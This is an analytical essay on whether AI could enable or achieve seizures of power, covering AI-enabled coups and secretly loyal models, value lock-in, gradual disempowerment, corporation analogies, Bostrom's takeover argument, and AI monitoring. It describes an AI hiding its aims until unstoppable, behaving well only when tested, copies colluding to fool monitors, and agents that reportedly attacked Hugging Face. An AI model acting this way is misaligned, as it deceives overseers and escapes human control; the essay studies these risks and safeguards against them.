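Rulers depend on many other people to carry out their orders, and those people may refuse even orders they understand. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official did dismiss the prosecutor, but the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new one, and Nixon resigned the following August.

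Secret plans are especially vulnerable when they need many people, because any one of them can expose the plan. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance that it stays secret is about 95%.

Real plotters don't decide independently, and some coups have needed very few of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) with 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana with ten. These worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

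Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection even in a democracy. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. They estimate that the largest AI company's computers might perform about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17, so those computers could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. This calculation makes the very large assumption that AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

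They are most worried about three developments. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve their trainer. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves, which would make them much better than everyone else at planning and hacking. The table lists the main ways they think someone could then take power, with the safeguard they propose for each.

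| Route | How it would work | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys the head of state even when an order is illegal | Divide control so that nobody can direct enough systems alone |
| Secret loyalty | A developer's AI serves one executive and passes this loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, including military ones | Audit models and their training data, and buy from several developers |
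| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking tools disables some military systems and takes over others | Use the same tools to secure those systems first |
| A secret arsenal | AI designs and makes weapons without human staff who might report it | Require government oversight of weapons research |
| Erosion from within | An elected leader replaces officials with loyal AI and uses it against opponents | Ban partisan use of government AI, and share strategic abilities widely |

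Secret loyalty is probably the hardest of these to guard against. Training it into an AI system is difficult at present and needs many skilled people, some of whom would probably reveal it. But a chief executive whose AI systems did all the research could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same for the one after. By the time an army bought one of these systems, the tampering might be several generations old.

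Developers could prevent much of this through the model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Davidson and colleagues want every spec to tell models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or bypass security. They also want several people to review the code used in training, and developers to record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that later tampering could be detected. These safeguards have to work even against a company's own senior executives, who are best placed to demand exceptions.

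A well-trained AI soldier could be safer than a human one, because inspectors can run a copy of the model through 10,000 simulated coups to see what it does, which they can't do with a general. But they need to do more than talk to the model. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model did not.

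AI would also have to handle cases the rules do not cover. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be acting lawfully. A model usually has less information than a human officer about what is going on, and someone could feed it false reports. A plotter could also try different legal arguments on a copy of the model until one worked. Testing therefore helps whoever has access to the model, which is a good reason to give access to legislators and outside auditors as well as to the executive.

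Events in 2026 make one of the proposed safeguards look weaker. Davidson and colleagues hoped that developers would write limits into their government contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. When Anthropic insisted on such limits, the administration looked for suppliers that did not require them.

Other obstacles to a seizure of power remain. Rival developers' best models are similarly capable, so no group has long had an ability that all the others lacked. A plotter could not rely on today's models to keep a secret or stick to a plan, given what OpenAI's agents did. Every developer also buys chips and electricity from companies whose workers could refuse to supply it. To stop depending on these suppliers, a developer would need its own robots, factories and power stations, and it could hardly build them unnoticed.

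### Leaders who die

Rulers who keep the loyalty of their soldiers still die, and their successors often have different aims. General Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor. In 1969 the prince swore to uphold the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections 19 months later.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, could end such changes. They think an institution run by AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, perhaps far longer. Their argument has roughly four steps.

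- The founders record their goals exactly. A written constitution leaves a lot open to interpretation, so they could also store AI systems that understand what the founders meant and can answer questions about new cases.
- They build AI systems that want to carry out those goals. This assumes that someone has solved the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend.
- The institution prevents its AI from drifting. It compares working systems with the stored originals and replaces any that have changed, and systems check one another's decisions.
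- The institution survives attack. It spreads itself out in case of disasters, and it has enough economic and military power to defeat rebels and rivals.

The first step is the most secure. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and one intact copy is enough to repair the rest. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. Over a million years, the risk is one in 100 trillion.

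This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the repair software, or a person with permission to edit the copies, could corrupt all ten at once. Preserving the words is also much easier than deciding what they require. A medieval bishop could have written down his goals in great detail without giving any useful guidance on birth control pills. Stored AI advisers could say what the founders would probably have wanted, but the founders might have disagreed with one another.

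The last step needs the most power. Davidson and colleagues, one of whom also wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, accept that other countries could prevent lock-in if the people who set it up controlled only one state, though countries might sign treaties not to interfere with one another. A company would be in a much weaker position than a state because it would have to outlast its own government.

Holden Karnofsky, who did much to popularise the idea of lock-in, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that his own account of it was "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* sets out the reasoning much more fully, but it covers only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would want to do it. Rulers usually like to be able to change their minds, and locking in their goals would mean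 giving that up.

AI companies today are a long way from preserving anything for centuries. Rivals soon overtake each leading model, and developers retire old models within a few years, so a company that relied on AI staff would face a change of generation far more often than Spain did. Its founder's goals would have to survive every change, and training a new model can go wrong or give it slightly different goals.

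Automation could still weaken the effect of a leader's death well before lock-in is possible. Franco's heir found ministers, officials and army officers who were willing to help change the regime. The heir to an automated government might inherit AI systems trained to treat the dead leader's wishes as binding, and might not have permission to retrain them.

### Governments that need taxpayers

Even a ruler with obedient soldiers and a settled succession may still have to bargain with the population, because the ruler needs people to work and pay taxes. In 1918, after four years of a world war that depended on mass armies and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, including many soldiers who had not had it before, and to most women over 30.

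Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this bargaining power without a coup or a rebellious AI. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because both systems need human labour and thought to function. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A worker can buy a cup of coffee because other people worked to produce it and her own wages paid for it.

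If AI does people's work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies that insist on human staff lose business to those that don't. Governments also tax and regulate human employment much more heavily than AI, which gives companies another reason to choose AI. Young people and employers stop paying for training in jobs that AI may soon take over, so people become less able to compete even before the AI is ready.

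Each loss makes the next harder to resist. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but the companies automating those jobs would have more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have little financial reason to listen to voters.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a basic income from the state, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Boycotts and strikes would achieve little in either case.

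Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), with more emphasis on the incentives of the powerful. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior staff and then replacing more senior people. A state or company that no longer earned its money from people would have less reason to pay for their education and health. They compare this with the "resource curse", in which some governments with large incomes from oil or minerals neglect their citizens.

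The critical paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote, and would do so for years before their votes stopped counting. AI companies also need customers, most of whom sell to people with wages. American towns and states were already delaying data centres in 2026, when few people had lost a job to AI.

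### What the oil states show

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this argument, since their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. The evidence from them is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed it in 2015 and concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps start civil wars in poorer countries. He found much less evidence that other minerals have these effects.

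In 2011, however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make a country less democratic. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, instead of comparing oil states with other states. Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have been poor and badly governed before anyone found oil there.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil did make a move to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil money hinders democracy once it goes directly to the government.

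The evidence on prosperity has a similar problem. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in the 1990s that countries relying heavily on resource exports had grown more slowly since 1970. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that a country may rely on resource exports because its other industries have failed. When they measured the resources in the ground rather than export reliance, the harmful effect disappeared.

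These findings only partly support *The Intelligence Curse*. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but there is little sign that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway found its oil in 1969, when it already had a strong parliament and honest officials, and has saved most of the money for its citizens. The leading AI companies are in the United States, which is also an established democracy, although its institutions are under more strain than Norway's were.

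Rulers who don't need taxes may still spend money on their people to stay in power. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay. The oil states may be too encouraging a comparison, though, because even the richest of them needs human police and soldiers. A government with reliable AI police would have less to fear from protesters and less reason to spend money on appeasing them.

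Pensioners are a more hopeful precedent. Most of them do no paid work, yet democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote in large numbers and most people think they deserve it. A population without jobs could keep its influence in the same way, as long as officials and soldiers, human or artificial, still complied with election results.

For now, governments depend on taxes from workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of the US federal government's revenue in the 2024 financial year, and taxes on company profits about 11%. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that this balance is worth watching. A government that came to rely on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would have a reason to protect them from competitors, courts and voters, and voters would by then have less bargaining power. Spreading the ownership of AI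 companies' profits, or writing the public's share into law, would be much easier while most revenue still comes from people's wages.

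## Whether a superhuman AI can be compared with a corporation or an empire

Writers on AI disagree about whether the history of companies and empires is any guide to dealing with an AI system that holds power for itself. A president or chief executive who replaced their staff with AI would still be a person, whom a court could send to prison, but if the system itself held power, there would be nobody to arrest. It might also think much better than the people trying to control it, an advantage that no king or company has had.

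### States and companies as artificial agents

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that states and companies are artificial agents far stronger than individual people, who have lived with them for centuries. A state can fight a war or build a railway network, which no individual can do, and it outlasts the people who work for it. Runciman, who teaches politics at Cambridge, takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called the state an "Artificiall Man" and compared it to a watch.

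States and companies can pursue aims that few of their members chose, and some have done terrible harm. But people have learned to sue, tax and dissolve companies, and to limit governments with constitutions and elections. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), societies need to adapt these checks and balances to AI.

Runciman separates the ability to act from the ability to think, and says a state is superhuman only in how much it can do. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. The record of controlling states and companies therefore covers agents with enormous strength and roughly human intelligence, but none that could outthink everyone.

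The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely even with a superhuman AI. In *Prefer law to values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares the problem to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respected property and kept the peace. Hanson expects people to be in a similar position once machines are vastly more capable than humans. People would have little work to offer but could live well on what they owned, as long as the machines applied the same law to people as to each other.

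AI systems might not extend reliable legal protection to people. Many societies have had reliable law for some people and a different law for others. The United States in the 19th century protected its citizens' property fairly well while taking land that its own treaties had guaranteed to Native Americans. Hanson's arrangement would be safer if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and kept money in the same banks, because nobody could then easily take one group's property without disrupting the other's.

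Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the usual argument for an AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. The argument is that advanced AI systems will have goals, that these goals will probably differ from human ones in disastrous ways, and that systems more capable than people will achieve their goals. Corporations also pursue goals, profit is not the same as human welfare, and a large company can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect companies to wipe out humanity, so the argument must be leaving something out.

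Grace suggests that companies are restrained by the people who make them up, and that they may also be too stupid or too inconsistent to take over the world. She accepts that AI may lack these restraints, but says that anyone making the argument then has to mention them and show that AI lacks them.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, says that Grace chose the wrong organisations, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Her conclusion looks less comforting when applied to governments. The United States and Russia could kill a large part of humanity within hours, and they have come close to doing so by accident. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. His judgement is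 an example of the human restraint Grace has in mind, which a fully automated system would have lacked.

### Problems that do not divide

Companies are superhuman at work that they can split into pieces small enough for one person to do. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from a reference site that AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped create, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than find the strongest player available.

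The introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have matched Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

The best-known test of a crowd against one expert is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. More than 50,000 people took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and four young players advised the crowd. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

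The crowd played far better than its average member, mostly because it was well organised. One of its four advisers was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about collective work, notes that the crowd played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three disagreed. He thinks she succeeded because she was at the centre of the discussion and had seen more of other people's analysis than stronger players had.

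Kasparov's rating was several hundred points higher than Krush's. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is 400 points weaker can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

or about 9% of the available points. The crowd gave Kasparov a much harder game than that suggests, so organisation can add a good deal even to a task that doesn't divide neatly. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* also finds, in a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence.

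Adding more people helps much less when most of them misunderstand the problem. Suppose 101 amateurs vote between two chess moves, and each has a 60% chance of seeing which is better. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose the better move looks like a mistake, so each amateur has only a 40% chance of choosing it. The majority will then be right about 2% of the time, and a larger crowd would do even worse. A much stronger player wins by finding moves of this kind. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and today's chess programs would beat him or any crowd of unaided amateurs.

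Managers' fear of legal punishment also restrains companies, and a single AI system might have no equivalent restraint. Arbital points out that an executive who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison personally, while most of the gain would go to the company. An AI system whose copies all had the same goals would have no managers with separate interests. Arbital concludes that people who call superintelligent machines no more dangerous than companies are relying on a poor analogy.

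### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the main argument that one AI system could overcome everyone else. Bostrom imagines a system that becomes better than people at AI research and uses this to improve itself. It then becomes extremely good at other things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. It cooperates while it is still weak, because people would stop it if they knew its aims, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

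Whether one system reaches vastly superhuman ability before any other depends on how long the change from human-level ability takes compared with the gap between competitors. If the leader is six months ahead and the change takes two weeks, the leader will finish before its nearest rival starts. If the change takes twenty years, several systems will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a change lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

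Faster thinking would make a short lead more valuable. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could fit almost 17 years of thinking into a two-month lead. It could use that time to write software or plan a campaign, but factories and laboratory experiments would still run at their usual pace.

The closest historical case is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, its leaders could not be sure of winning another war, and many Americans would have been horrified by an unprovoked attack. Bostrom discusses this case and argues that an AI system might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it might have no moral objection and its copies would not disagree about what to do.

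An AI system could still be unsure of winning. A failed attempt would reveal its aims, so a cautious system might wait until it was almost certain, while its rivals improved. Grace adds that taking over the world would require enormous resources and that very few goals call for it. A system trying to increase one shop's sales would usually do better by improving the shop. Bostrom's supporters can correctly reply that the resources needed fall as a system becomes more capable, but nobody knows how quickly.

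The evidence from 2026 does not favour a sudden leap. The leading developers are within months of one another, and measured progress has been steady. But this evidence cannot refute Bostrom's argument, which is about what happens after AI takes over its own development, because AI has not yet done so.

### Whether intelligence brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would more or less automatically become powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will be large but take decades. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but tools and institutions have made people much more powerful. On this view, an intelligent system with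 no money, machinery or permissions has little power, and people can decide how much of these to give it.

Grace makes a similar case with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge and trade that millions of other people built up. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people and several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

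Her comparison is weaker for an AI system that can be copied, because a million copies of von Neumann who had all read the same library would be more like a civilisation than a genius in a cave. Grace accepts this, and thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over, while systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not.

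Better thinking also helps more with some tasks than with others. In slides on the essay, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess, and distinguishes three limits on human ability. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, which is where computers help most. Writers are limited by how good a text can be. Medical researchers are limited by a lack of knowledge, which they have to get from patients and experiments.

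Chess can illustrate his side of the argument too. If a top chess program starts without its queen, a grandmaster with plenty of time should win, because the extra material outweighs the program's better play. With a smaller handicap, such as a missing knight, programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games. An AI system that began without money, legal rights or robots would also have a large handicap. People would keep their advantage only if they didn't gradually give the system those things, and if they had enough time to think.

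Grace says AI systems might stay weak because they cannot own property, earn wages or vote. But under Hanson's system of shared law, they would have a reason to keep the peace partly because they could trade and own things. A government could hardly rely fully on both safeguards, since denying AI systems property would keep them poorer but also give them less to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up partly by using AI as a tool. In chess, this worked only for a time. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. People may remain useful for much longer in work where the goals are disputed or the facts are hard to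 get.

### Persuasion and hacking in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will, but that Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035.

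In experiments published in 2026, AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders, including when people were deciding whether to donate real money. This is evidence against the view that human persuasion was already close to its limit. It does not quite settle the prediction, because someone who gives a few pounds to a charity may be glad to have done so. Persuading an engineer to hand over the passwords to a power station is much harder, and she may have rules to follow and colleagues and other AI systems to warn her.

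Hacking is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. A system that understands software better than its defenders can take control of computers directly, without acquiring a factory or an army. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained some power this way, but lost it when the people who controlled the machines intervened.

The results suggest that intelligence brings power fairly quickly where a system can act through computers or conversation, and more slowly where the system needs new knowledge, materials or buildings. As people connect more banks, factories and weapons to computers, AI systems can gain power fairly quickly in more areas, even if the systems themselves do not improve.

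### Where the comparison holds

The table sets out six features that affect how far the history of companies and empires applies.

| Feature | Earlier powers | A superhuman AI system | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thought and acted at human speed | Could think many times faster, but would still wait for physical work | Harder |
| Number of copies | Had to recruit and train each new worker | Could run as many copies as its chips allowed | Harder, up to the supply of chips |
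| Shared goals | Soldiers, officials and managers had interests of their own | Copies would probably have similar goals | Harder if the goals are bad, though a fault found in one copy is easier to find in the rest |
| Need for human hands | Could do nothing without people | Still needs people to make chips, run power stations and repair machines | Easier, until robots can do the work |
| Ability to hide | Could hide misconduct, but not armies or land | Could hide its aims and small copies, but not large data centres | Harder |
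| Rivals of similar strength | Usually had some | Has several in 2026 | Easier, unless the rivals cooperate |

A superhuman AI's speed would affect courts and legislatures most. The Google advertising case took 43 months. A system thinking 100 times as fast as a person would have had the equivalent of about 358 years in that time to plan its next move. Governments could narrow the gap by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a shutdown, so that officials would not have to start deliberating during an emergency.

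Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows how hard it is to test something that can recognise a test. From 2009 the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test would present the same problem, but it might also work out what the inspectors planned to try next. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the cheating and could later testify, whereas the developers of a deceptive AI system might not know that it was deceptive.

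AI systems still need people to keep them running, which is their strongest remaining similarity with earlier powers. As long as a system needs this help, it has to persuade, pay or trick people into giving it, and those people can refuse. The comparison with companies therefore seems reasonably good for AI systems like those of 2026, which depend on human owners and have close rivals. It would be a poor guide to a system that thought much faster than people, had millions of loyal copies and could maintain its own machines. Those abilities are unlikely to arrive together, so people may have some warning, but speed and copying seem closer than chip factories run by robots.

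### Using AI systems to check one another

Other AI systems may help people constrain a superhuman one. In Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), Hanson predicts something like today's capitalism, in which many organisations supply many AI systems and the best in each field has several competitors of similar ability. Law and competition would push them all to behave. An AI system that tried to seize power would face others that were equally fast and skilled, as an ambitious state usually faces other states.

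Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out. He reasons that the systems might be able to examine each other's code to see whether a promise was reliable, which people could not do. In a passage quoted in *Why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson finds it implausible that all such systems would naturally join together.

European history has examples of rival powers both dividing a weaker country and protecting one. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the 18th century, and each feared the others' growth, so they divided Poland among themselves in three stages. By 1795 it no longer existed as a state. In Belgium's case, the great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, partly because it did not want Germany to control the coast opposite. Rivalry protects a weak country when one of its stronger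 neighbours would lose by its defeat. Similarly, people would be safer if some AI systems had goals that depended on human welfare than if the systems were merely rivals.

Copies of one model could collude without communicating, by letting each other's bad behaviour pass because they have the same goals. Different developers' models might also share flaws if one had learned from the other's answers. If a single monitor misses 10% of dangerous acts, three independent monitors would together miss only 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw or collusion makes all three miss an act, they will miss at least 5%, and adding a hundred more of the same kind won't bring the rate below that.

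People would also need to know which system to believe. A judge can learn from two lawyers who both know more than she does, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This stops working if the lawyers have secretly agreed on the result, or if the argument becomes so technical that the judge picks the better speaker. Unusually persuasive AI systems make the second problem worse.

Developers can test their monitors to some extent. In a 2023 study, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a flaw in them. One method used the weaker GPT-3.5, which the researchers trusted not to plot against them, to look for suspicious work. Another used a second copy of GPT-4 as the monitor and mixed in programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. If the monitor ignored flaws to protect the other copy, it would also have to ignore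 the planted ones, and the researchers would notice.

That trick works only if the monitor cannot tell a planted flaw from a real one, and a system much cleverer than the people who planted the flaw might be able to. The weaker monitor can report only what it understands. Developers could use each generation of trusted models to check a slightly stronger one, but they would have to pause to establish that each new model was trustworthy before using it to check the next.
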